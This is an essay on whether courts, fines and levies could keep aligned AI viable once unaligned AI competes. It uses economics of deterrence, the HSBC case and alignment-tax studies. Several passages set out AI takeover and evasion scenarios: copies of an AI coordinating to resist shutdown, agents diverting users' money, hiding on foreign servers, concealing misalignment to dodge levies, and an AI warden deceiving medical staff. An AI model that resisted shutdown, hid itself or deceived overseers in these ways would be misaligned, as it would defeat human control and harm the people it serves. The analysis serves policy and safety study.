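# Whether human enforcement power survives once unaligned AI is competitive

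## What is the argument that AI could escape human enforcement?

Human enforcement power is the ability of states, courts and regulators to detect a violation, identify who is responsible and impose a consequence that the violator cannot escape. It lets a firm behave well without losing business to firms that behave badly. Some writers on AI safety doubt that this protection would last in a world with powerful AI systems whose goals differ from those of the people they work for. If such systems did the same work as the best alternatives at the same cost, and were fast and easy to copy, courts and police might no longer be stronger than the systems.

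Two factories could sell the same paint, each spending $90 a drum on materials, wages and energy. The first spends another $10 a drum on treating its waste, and the second dumps its waste in the river. Customers buy the cheaper paint, the price falls towards $90, and the first factory loses money on every drum until it closes or starts dumping too. But if a regulator fines the second factory an average of $12 for every drum it sells, including drums from years without an inspection, dumping costs $102 a drum against $100 for clean production, and the clean factory stays in business.

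In *When Competition Corrupts*, the economist Kaushik Basu modelled what happens when fines don't stop firms from breaking the law. Some firms in his model save money, perhaps by paying a bribe to avoid installing legally required environmental safeguards. If the market is competitive enough, these firms drive out the honest ones.

### Alignment, competitiveness and the alignment tax

The same problem arises when AI systems take the place of the factories. An *aligned* AI tries to do what the people it serves want, while an unaligned one pursues its own goals when they differ from what those people want. A system is *competitive* if it can do the same work as the best available alternative at about the same cost. The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned system instead of the most efficient unaligned one. It corresponds to the $10 for waste treatment.

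Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, roughly quantified these ideas in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that does the same task, and its safety by the fraction of its output that the user captures. The rest of the output goes to whatever other ends the system pursues.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an aligned system produces $90 of value and gives all of it to its user. The best unaligned system produces $100 but diverts $5 to purposes its user never chose, leaving him $95. A user who considers only his own return would pick the unaligned system. Fining him more than $5 would reverse that choice, but it would not affect the $5 the system had already used for its own ends.

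Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* separated two sources of the tax. Engineers may find it harder to get an AI to pursue what people want than something easy to measure, such as clicks. The values themselves may also be a disadvantage, because an AI that keeps to moral rules whatever the payoff gives up some profitable moves. Better engineering could eliminate the first source and leave the second, so a perfectly aligned AI that refuses to steal for its owner would still face a rival that steals.

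### The strategy-stealing assumption

An alignment tax might seem harmless if the people who bear it own nearly everything. Christiano made that hope precise. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, divided among 99 groups with 1% each. If the AI is no better at gaining influence than any of these groups, it has no way to pull ahead of them, and humans together keep their 99% share in the long run.

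The argument depends on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one. The term comes from game theory and does not imply theft or even imitation. For example, if an unaligned AI can get rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade shares just as well and give its users the profit. Christiano's version concerns flexible influence, such as money or computers, because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run and need resources they can later use for any purpose.

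With an alignment tax, each of the 99 groups can still attempt the unaligned AI's plan, but its own AI earns less on every dollar. The unaligned AI's 1% then compounds faster than the other 99%, and the human share shrinks a little each year even without an attack. Christiano considers a failure to align AI the most important way for the assumption to fail, but he also lists others that have little to do with efficiency. For example, a machine that can do without a living biosphere can threaten to release a plague, and people cannot credibly make the same threat. Carlsmith adds a more exotic case, which he calls "locust-like" values. Agents that want only to grow will burn resources for a small gain in speed, and anyone who wanted those resources for something else would hesitate to copy them.

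Besides matching the minority's returns, the 99% majority could tax unaligned systems, refuse to trade with them or switch them off. Christiano's Arbital essay relies on such measures to make up for small efficiency gaps, though he doubts that they could do so for very large ones. Enforcement therefore allows aligned AI to survive even if it is somewhat less efficient, and the argument that follows disputes this.

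### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has no canonical statement. Pieced together from several writers, it runs:

1. Ethical firms survive in competitive markets partly because the state punishes rivals that cut costs by doing wrong.
2. The punishment works because the state is stronger than any firm.
3. Competitive unaligned AI could remove that superiority.
4. So nobody can assume that enforcement will protect aligned AI from unaligned rivals.

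Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes the market pressure behind the first premise. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct but buys less of it when his income falls. When a rival cuts its costs by hiring children or bribing an official to lower its tariffs, the market price falls. The honest owner then earns less and becomes less willing to pay for ethical conduct. Protesters can discourage Nike from using child labour because its brand gives it profit to spare, but a subcontractor with no margin cannot afford to comply.

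Shleifer only weakly supports the premise, however. He expected regulation to lose often to cost-cutting competition, especially where the state has limited enforcement powers. His optimism rested on economic growth, because richer societies are willing to pay for more ethical behaviour, through government enforcement as well as private choice. So the protection in the first premise is real but patchy, and firms have reasons to obey besides fear of fines.

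The second premise mostly appears in passing. The closest statement of it is in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. He observes that a corporation operates among other corporations of equal size, larger alliances of corporations, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners it depends on. The humans in all of these groups think as fast as the corporation's own staff and are at least as clever. This claim is broader than saying that the state is stronger than the corporation. By Yudkowsky's account, a firm that defied a court would also lose its bank and its suppliers, and probably many of its employees. An AI would have to escape all of these constraints, which makes the third premise harder to establish than if the AI only had to overcome a police force.

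The core of the third premise comes from a remark by Christiano, quoted in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. He wrote that humans were "previously the sole superpower" and that AI introduces a competitor. He compares this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. Similarly, AI systems that had grown rich on agency rents, the share they keep for themselves, would be harmless until a conflict began, but humans would then face an opponent whose wealth they had financed.

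In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many AIs humans could face, without assuming superhuman intelligence. He imagines the first AI able to do roughly whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could reuse the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

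Numbers alone would not give the AIs the force to resist humans, though. At the start the copies would be running on their developer's machines, and someone could cut the power. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but thinks a large population of them would find some way to protect itself from shutdown. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against humans. Without that assumption, several hundred million copies are a very large workforce, and the police could use some of them.

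The obvious reply to the third premise is that an unaligned AI would face governments with their own AI, as well as most of the world's other AI owners, who want to keep their property rights. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies and states does not help if the AIs on every side have more in common with one another than with their owners. His answer is much weaker if many of the AIs are aligned.

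Other writers doubt that aligned AI would be enough even then. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that its owners are people and companies who must obey the law, so an AI built to defend them could not break into a hostile system's servers, while the law would not restrain the hostile system. This argument carries limited weight, because legislators can give the police powers that a private defender lacks. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, names obstacles that changing the law would not remove: attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust a good AI enough to let it act.

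The argument also has a timing problem. When unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, states are still superior and could use that advantage. They lose it only if the 1% grows a long way before anyone acts, or if speed and copying make a system dangerous while it still has few resources. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* names him as one proponent of the view that liability and competition will limit harm from AI as they limit harm from companies. He does not fear an AI coup, because he expects progress to come in many small, widely distributed steps. But according to the same page, his view relies on AI systems following the existing legal order, and even smooth progress might reach a point at which AI systems can coordinate among themselves to take power. The main dispute is over how fast and how evenly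 AI will advance, which the examples of the paint factories and the 99 groups can't resolve.

### How far is a powerful AI like a corporation?

Hanson's side of the dispute draws on centuries of experience with companies. Others have also compared companies to AI. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* cites the novelist Charlie Stross, who has called corporations "slow AIs".

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry accepts much of the comparison between corporations and AI. Corporations can plan, understand the world broadly and deceive people, because the humans in them can. They far outperform any individual on work that divides well among many people. Boeing, for example, designs a better airliner than its best engineer could alone. Some companies, including tobacco firms, have at times behaved like psychopaths towards everyone else. Governments have therefore already had to restrain large,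 capable organisations whose aims conflict with the public's.

The likeness between companies and AI ends at tasks that cannot be divided among people. To win at Go in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better than to let its strongest player play. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World". Adding staff does not make a company think faster, and a company can do little to improve its employees' brains. An AI, by contrast, could run faster on better hardware, revise its own algorithms and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

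The people inside a corporation matter more for enforcement than the corporation's skill at tasks like chess. A chief executive who could go to prison may turn down a very profitable crime, because the company would get most of the gain while she carried the legal risk. Even a ruthless firm is made up of people who would resist a plan that killed them. Much of the law's power over companies depends on such personal fears, and an AI system has no staff to feel them.

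Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that is far more intelligent than any human. Some of the differences he draws between corporations and AI depend on this extreme case, such as an AI's ability to design its own organisms after solving protein folding. An AI's speed, its ability to copy itself and its lack of human members do not depend on it, and those are the differences that would cause problems for a court. He also warns that the fact that societies have survived corporations does not show they would survive a superintelligent AI, and that the harm corporations do is no reason to dismiss the danger from a superintelligence.

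### Punishing the owner, stopping the system, choosing to act

"Can the state enforce its laws against AI?" combines three questions that have different answers. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps by acting on computers and accounts. Suppose a shipping company uses an unaligned agent to schedule a country's port traffic, and the agent has been secretly diverting money.

The state can clearly punish the owner here, because the company has assets and an address, and its directors want to avoid court. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the available tools, including agency fines and civil damages, and notes that lawsuits are one of the main routes to redress in the near term because federal legislation is moving slowly. An article in Lawfare agrees that the threat of damages can push AI developers towards safer practice, but gives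 lawsuits only a secondary role.

The third premise is about whether the state can stop the system itself. Fining the shipping company does not delete a copy of the agent that is running on rented servers abroad, with money in an account under someone else's name. Stopping that copy requires finding it and reaching the machines. A long record of successful lawsuits against AI companies would be little evidence that the state can do this.

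The government may know exactly where the agent runs and still choose not to shut it down, because the ports would stop without it. Christiano told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if nothing else does the work comparably well, people who want to stop delegating to AI have no alternative, and opting out becomes a hard coordination problem. They may also be unsure whether anything is going wrong. A state in that position would still have its police, its courts and physical access to the servers, but it would let the agent keep scheduling ships.

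## Why do firms obey courts and regulators today?

According to the argument, punishment works because the state is stronger than any firm. Yet most managers file their accounts and install the filters that the law requires without a visit from the police. They may do so because they expect the police to come if they don't. They may also think that people should obey the law, or know that their staff wouldn't help them break it. A firm whose managers have either of the last two reasons might keep obeying a state that had grown weaker.

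### The coercion account

The sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined a state as a community that "successfully" claims to be the only rightful user of force in its territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. A nightclub's doorman may throw out a drunk customer, for example, but may not imprison him. The word "successfully" means that the monopoly must exist in fact, so a state can lose it. Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only means that states use.

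*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) summarises the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin as defining laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by the ability and willingness to punish anyone who disobeys. A government may be able to punish a very large firm but unwilling to do it.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law*, advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He pays a lawyer to predict when he will run into a public force "so much stronger" than he is. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same size. If the owner of the dirty paint factory thinks this way, he will treat a $12 fine on each drum as the price of using the river.

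Holmes used the bad man to teach lawyers the difference between law and morals. He did not claim that everyone thinks that way, and he believed that the practice of law tends to make good citizens. The public force also has limits, as Holmes recognised, because the state can overpower any one person but not a whole population at once. He had heard a Professor Agassiz say that a German population would rise up if someone added two cents to the price of a glass of beer. Holmes thought a statute that did so would be "empty words", because nobody could enforce it.

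### When does breaking the law pay?

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, expressed the bad man's kind of reasoning as a formula. He assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. Let Y be his income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the penalty, with prison converted into an equivalent sum of money. His expected utility from the offence is

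p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value he places on each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. If obeying the law would bring him nothing extra, a violation pays whenever the gain is larger than the probability of detection times the penalty.

Suppose a chemical company can save $10m by ignoring a safety rule, and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it. A $40m penalty would cost the company $8m on average, so it would gain $2m on average by breaking the rule. A $60m penalty would cost $12m on average, so the company would do better to obey.

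Now suppose the company has only $45m in total, including the $10m it saved. A court can impose the $60m penalty but can't collect more than $45m, so the expected cost falls to $9m and the violation is profitable again. Raising the penalty to $1bn wouldn't change that, but raising the chance of detection to 25% would, because a quarter of $45m is more than $10m.

A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the penalty that the law would impose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects accident prevention. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on safety.

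Shavell found that under strict liability, which makes injurers pay for any accident they cause, people with very few assets take no care. A negligence rule works better because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing, which can make care worth the expense even for someone who could not pay for the whole accident. Insurance helps less because someone with $30,000 who bought cover for the full $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of his premium on losses he would never have had to bear. A later paper by Shavell (2005) considers a minimum asset requirement, which would keep people out of a dangerous activity unless they owned enough to pay for harm.

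The judgment-proof problem also rules out a cheap way of enforcing the law. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those very heavily. But with a 1% chance of detection, it would take a fine of more than $1bn to deter a violation that gains a company $10m. Few companies could pay that, so the state has to spend money on inspectors. An AI agent with no property of its own would leave a court even less to take, and if it had copies elsewhere, it might not lose much by being deleted.

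### What a firm cannot resist

Becker's condition assumes that a convicted offender suffers the penalty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite the philosopher David Luban's distinction between Holmes's bad man and a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs the people who come to collect it. The bad man complies if he believes that a fine is likely, but the state needs superior strength to make the very bad man pay.

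If the chemical company refused to pay, a court could order its bank to hand over the money, and bailiffs could sell its machinery. Prosecutors could seek prison sentences for managers who hid the evidence. In a licensed industry, a regulator could stop the firm from trading. A bank, for example, can't take deposits without a licence, even if it hires guards.

Other sanctions are possible because a corporation is a legal creation. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes. Courts can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law, although they regard this as an extreme remedy. In some cases they can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, which limits people's ability to avoid liability by using a company with no assets. Directors who intentionally make their company break the law violate their duty to it,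 and the authorities can ban some offenders from running companies.

The state can also hurt a firm just by refusing to help it. A company can sell goods on credit because a court will make the customer pay. Without that backing, its customers could keep the goods and ignore the bill. Drug gangs, whose contracts no court will enforce, often collect their debts by violence, but the police would soon intervene if a chemical company tried this.

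Most of these measures need little physical force from the state. They work because bank clerks freeze accounts when a judge tells them to, and because suppliers don't want to deal with a firm that defies the law. Yudkowsky similarly observes that a corporation depends on many other people who can withdraw their cooperation. The state is stronger than a firm partly because it has police and prisons, and partly because almost everyone else sides with the court.

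### HSBC and the penalty nobody wanted to impose

A state can have all of these powers and still hesitate to use them. In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted to serious failures in its controls against money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice, drug traffickers had laundered at least $881m through the bank. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9bn, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after five years if the bank kept to the deal. They charged none of its executives. The payment equalled about five weeks of the bank's 2012 pre-tax profit of $20.6bn.

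*Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC and that senior officials had decided against it. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had written to the head of the Federal Reserve to warn of the danger to financial stability. A money-laundering conviction would have forced the American regulator to consider revoking the charter of HSBC's US bank. In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could damage the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute.

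HSBC had no defense against the US government revoking its charter, and it accepted an outside monitor as part of its settlement. It escaped the heaviest penalty because that penalty would have hurt so many other people. In Austin's terms, the government had the ability to impose it but not the willingness.

This weakens deterrence much as the judgment-proof problem does, although the causes are almost opposite. A small firm may escape the full penalty because it has too few assets to pay it, while a very large bank may escape it because the penalty would do too much harm to everyone else. In both cases, a manager who reasons like Holmes's bad man will act on the penalty he expects rather than the one the statute allows. Still, $1.9bn is a lot of money, and the case is evidence of weakened enforcement rather than of a firm above the law.

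### Obedience without fear

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that an account of law based on threats left out the people who accept its rules. Kolt explains that Hart expected people in a well-functioning legal system to take an *internal point of view*. They use the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's behaviour, and don't merely predict what will happen to rule-breakers. A driver who waits at a red light at three in the morning with nobody in sight may be doing this. O'Keefe and colleagues note that he need not think the rule is morally right. He only has to be disposed to follow it and to criticise people who don't.

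In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler looked for evidence of such attitudes. He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and the courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought punishment was. Personal morality had a stronger influence than legitimacy, and fear of punishment had little.

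Tyler's respondents may have misreported their own behaviour, and most of the offences were minor. He also studied individuals, and someone who never drops litter might behave differently as the manager of a company that would save $10m by ignoring a safety rule. But it would be strange if people's respect for the law disappeared entirely at work. Even Becker's model includes a variable for everything besides the probability and size of the penalty that affects how often a person offends, and he mentions that education might increase "law-abidingness".

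So firms obey partly because they respect the law, and not only because the state is stronger. But respect for the law does not make it cheaper to treat waste, so honest firms are still exposed to the competition that Shleifer and Basu described. Even if almost all the managers in an industry were law-abiding, the few who cheat could take it over if nobody stopped them.

Hart saw sanctions as a guarantee that people who would obey voluntarily do not lose out to those who would not. On this view, fear does not have to be the normal motive for obedience, and regulators can leave most firms alone as long as they can reliably punish those that break the rules.

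That leaves the weaker premise that firms in a competitive market can afford to obey costly laws because the state is strong enough to punish rivals that don't. Firms with profit to spare may be able to obey even when rivals go unpunished, but the clean paint factory could not. The weaker premise is still enough for the argument about AI, because if the state could no longer punish unaligned competitors, good intentions would not keep other firms in business.

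### What human employees contribute

A chief executive who wants to break the law usually needs help from employees, such as an engineer who may have to falsify a test or an accountant who may have to hide a payment. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that under ordinary agency law, employees have no duty to follow illegal instructions, and a contract that requires them to break the law is unenforceable. If they take part in the crime, they can't escape liability by saying that the boss ordered it. They therefore have selfish as well as moral reasons to refuse, and some will report what they know.

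Suppose the chemical company needs ten employees to conceal its violation, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly small risks add up, since there is a 40% chance that at least one employee will report the violation. Adding the inspectors' 20% chance of catching it raises the chance of detection to about 52%. The $40m penalty, which was too small to deter the company before, now costs it nearly $21m on average, so the violation is no longer worth the risk.

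If the company replaces those ten people with software that never reports anything, the expected penalty drops back to $8m. The violation becomes profitable again, even though neither the law nor the state's strength has changed. In a real company the effect would probably be smaller, because colleagues influence one another and a dishonest boss can choose people he expects to keep quiet, though he can't be sure they will.

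O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal, the person or organisation they act for, and care about the law only because a violation might get that principal into trouble. They are especially worried about such agents in government, and give the example of a prison warden who fabricates a medical note to stop a prisoner from getting his medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden for damages, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf. But an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant federal statute, so he can't sue it. In a US state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he can't sue the state either. He also has no claim against the medical staff, because the AI deceived them.

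Lawmakers could try to punish the AI directly, and Kolt lists possible sanctions such as disabling an agent, confiscating its assets or destroying it. But developers may not want to build in sanctions that could lose them business, and humans may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are. Fear of prison deters an accountant because she has a life outside the company. An AI's motives could be very different from a person's, so Kolt doubts that the threat of sanctions would necessarily deter it.

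Replacing people with AI could also weaken obedience to the spirit of the law. Kolt quotes a thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and laws and tells it to make the "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some of which people might never notice. Human tax advisers also look for loopholes, but some refuse to use schemes that plainly defeat the law's purpose. A system that was only trying to maximise profit would have no reason to refuse.

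An AI workforce might help regulators in some ways. Software can keep a complete record of its instructions, which would make investigations easier, and developers could design agents to refuse illegal orders. But human employees have a conscience and a fear of prison whether or not their employer wants them to. Somebody has to choose to build a substitute into AI agents, and the firms most tempted to break the law would have the strongest reason to buy agents without one.

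## How large a competitive advantage could enforcement offset?

A $12 fine per drum protected the clean paint factory because dumping saved its rival only $10 per drum. An unaligned AI with a similar advantage could reinvest its savings to expand, and so save more the following year. The penalty needed to protect aligned systems therefore depends on how fast the advantage compounds.

### Christiano's efficiency gap

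People may choose an unaligned system for its higher returns. According to Christiano's essay on Arbital, they might also choose it because they agree with its goals or because someone who does offers them a subsidy. The larger the system's efficiency advantage, the faster its resources outgrow everyone else's.

He thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but probably couldn't handle a tenfold one. So he would rather see researchers raise safe systems from 10% to 90% of the best available efficiency than from 1% to 10%, and he sees little need to reach 100%. Weak social pressure might offset a small gap. For example, engineers generally prefer to work on projects they think will benefit people, which makes unsafe projects a little harder to staff. Offsetting a tenfold gap would take tight controls, such as an international ban.

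Christiano offers these as judgments, without a calculation, though he does estimate that a tenfold productivity boost in the current world would multiply a group's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade. The low figure compares the boost with average economic growth, and the high one with the return on other investments. He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the economy grows at 4% a year, ten times that is 40%, which multiplies a fortune by 29 in ten years. If ordinary investments return 10%, ten times that is 100%, so a fortune doubles every year and grows 1,024-fold in a decade.

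Neither figure accounts for the growth of everyone else's wealth. Allowing for it reduces the gains to about 20-fold and 395-fold. A system that started with one part in 100,000 of the world's resources would own half of them after about 39 years at the lower rate and 19 years at the higher one.

### The levy that would cancel the advantage

Consider an unaligned AI that holds 1% of all resources while the other 99% grows at 5% a year. To reach half, it has to outgrow the rest by a factor of 99. If it grows at a rate g, this takes

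ln 99 ÷ ln((1 + g) / 1.05) years.

A state could prevent this by taking part of the AI's gains each year. If the AI would otherwise grow at an annual rate g, the state would have to take a fraction 1 − 0.05/g of its gains to bring its growth down to 5%.

| Growth of the unaligned AI | Years until it holds half | Levy on its gains that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | about 970 | 9% |
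| 15% | about 50 | 67% |
| 50% | about 13 | 90% |

The top and bottom rows correspond roughly to Christiano's 10% and tenfold gaps, and they make his judgments look reasonable. Many companies already pay more than 9% of their profits in tax, and even if governments did nothing for a century, the AI growing at 5.5% would hold only 1.6% of resources. A 90% levy is far outside normal taxation. If a state managed only half of that levy, the AI would reach half of resources in about 24 years instead of 13.

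But a 10% gap in efficiency can produce a much larger gap in growth. A company that spends $100 a year making goods that sell for $105 earns 5%. A rival that makes the same goods for $90 earns $15 on its $90, or nearly 17%. Canceling that advantage would take a 70% levy on the rival's profit. If the goods sold for $150, the same saving would raise the return from 50% to 67%, and a 25% levy would be enough. So a small alignment tax is much harder to offset in a business with thin margins.

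The levy also has to fall only on unaligned systems. A tax on all AI earnings would slow the aligned systems too, and the unaligned ones would still grow faster. So the state would need to know which systems were unaligned, and those systems would have a reason to hide it.

### Evasion

Suppose lawyers, shell companies and hidden servers cost 20 cents for every dollar of gains they conceal. Under a 9% levy, hiding the money costs more than paying the levy. Under a 67% levy, hiding it saves 47 cents per dollar, and under a 90% levy it saves 70 cents.

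The savings then compound. An AI that starts with $1m, grows at 50% a year and completely evades the 90% levy has about $58m after ten years, before subtracting the cost of hiding the evasion, compared with $1.6m if it pays. An AI growing at 5.5% would have $1.71m if it evaded its 9% levy and $1.63m if it paid. The difference of about $80,000 would barely cover its legal fees.

A high levy also has to cover nearly everyone. If a tenth of the fast-growing AI's resources escaped it, they would start as 0.1% of the world's total and reach half in about 19 years. Taxing the other nine-tenths would have delayed that by about six years. If the AI's resources grew at 5.5%, the untaxed tenth would take about 1,450 years to reach half.

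Most of the money would be capital income, which governments already find hard to tax. Employers report wages automatically, but owners of capital can defer their income, move it abroad and claim deductions, as Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* explains.

A government might not even want to cancel an AI's competitive advantage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an AI that owns all the capital in the economy and a government that taxes it to support people. In one of their examples, the AI's capital returns 20% a year, and the best tax for the people takes about 11% of the capital, including that year's gains. This is almost two-thirds of the gains, but the capital still grows by about 7%, which the government wants because its future revenue depends on that growth. Such a policy works well for paying pensions but would be a poor way to contain an AI with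 goals of its own. The model also assumes that the AI pays what it owes.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that if a state can't enforce a strict rule and passes a lenient one instead, it could end up with less safety than if it had passed no rule.

Their game has two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and decides how much to invest in its performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as healthcare, and can add more of both before selling it. The companies share the revenue, which rises with performance and safety, and each extra unit of either costs more than the last. Before either company moves, the regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both.

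In the simplest case, the companies split the revenue equally and each voluntarily contributes 0.25 units of safety, giving the product 0.5. Suppose the regulator then bars the specialist from selling anything below 0.45. The product already meets this standard, but the generalist can now stop contributing to safety, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.45 before it can sell anything. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget, and the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with this kind of cost, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire, provided both companies would have invested in safety and performance without it.

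Stricter rules for both companies work much better. If the generalist has to supply 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have liked to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, which the rules make possible.

The game covers a single supply chain in which customers pay for safety and the regulator's penalties work. It has no foreign competitors and no AI that pursues its own goals. But it suggests that a state should be careful about regulating only the companies that use AI, because developers could respond by spending less on alignment.

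### Competition between states

A country that didn't impose the 90% levy could offer to host the AI for 20% of its gains, and both would profit. If other countries charged only 9%, the host would have almost nothing to offer. Christiano therefore thinks that the most efficient jurisdictions could offset a modest efficiency gap without international coordination. A developer that left the country with the best engineers, data centres and customers would probably lose more than the tenth it hoped to save.

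The history of other industries gives some reason for optimism. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. States compete through regulation only if firms cross borders in response to differences in the rules and governments write the rules with those moves in mind. The survey found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Political pressure within each place usually led to different standards. Where standards converged, governments had often harmonised them deliberately or copied one another.

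AI could meet these conditions more easily than a steelworks, since a developer can rent servers in another country and copy a model onto them. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes states that use their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, and companies that try to capture those rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs and harmonise their laws, but Lancieri expects the high stakes to push states towards isolation. A club that included the best places to build AI might sustain a modest levy, but a 90% levy would be harder to sustain because the first member to leave would gain so much.

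States can also weaken their rules to stay ahead of rivals, even when no company has threatened to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it doesn't achieve what its supporters want. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards may soon disappear. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules place little burden on developers. If he is wrong, the narrow gap strengthens the case for deregulation, because a rule that lowers performance by 3% would put a country with a 2% lead behind its rival.

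One country's restraint can even backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries developing AI, one of them ahead. In a calibration where the follower keeps racing, capping the leader's monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. Both countries gain if they slow down together, but their agreement lasts only while each would have time to respond if the other secretly cheated. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could plausibly build such an agreement and bring in their allies. Building one would become harder as more countries developed AI.

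### How large are alignment taxes in practice?

None of this would matter much if aligned AI were as good as the alternatives, and some people expect it to be better. Raw language models, which only continue a text, are of little use to most customers. Developers made them valuable by training them to follow instructions, which greatly narrows what they write. Nobody today would pay for some of the abilities that make unaligned AI frightening, such as planning billions of years ahead.

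*The case for a negative alignment tax* considers it very likely that researchers will find more safety techniques that improve an AI so much that even greedy companies have to use them. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* compares such techniques to solar and wind power, which were once an expensive luxury and are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. But it also says that renewables became cheap through deliberate research, policy support and scale, after decades of being expensive. Such techniques may also leave aligned systems at whatever disadvantage they had before, because developers of unaligned systems will adopt any technique that makes every AI more useful.

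*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of alignment work and the delay before release. Experiments have mostly measured lost performance, and some of the losses are large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model that reasons step by step on 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals. Its rate of harmful answers to dangerous questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on examples with longer reasoning lowered the average score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

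No company would want to choose between those two models. But the training on short refusals took ten minutes on eight chips, and more careful methods seem to do better. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the model's whole response, although only parts of it are critical for safety. Concentrating the changes on those parts gave a better trade-off. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data earlier in training and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

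Results also vary from model to model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes its loss of reasoning ability as slight, which was true for a small Llama model. But a small Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems dropped from 82% to 66%, while its truthfulness score rose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that methods for reducing the tax still left a slight tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and says the evidence does not justify assuming an unavoidable loss.

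This puts the performance tax much closer to Christiano's 10% than to his tenfold gap. But an exam score doesn't measure whether a model would divert its user's money. The experiments also compare a model with its own earlier version, while an aligned system would have to compete with the best unaligned system anyone could build. And they leave out the second of Carlsmith's two sources of the tax, the profitable things an AI with good values refuses to do.

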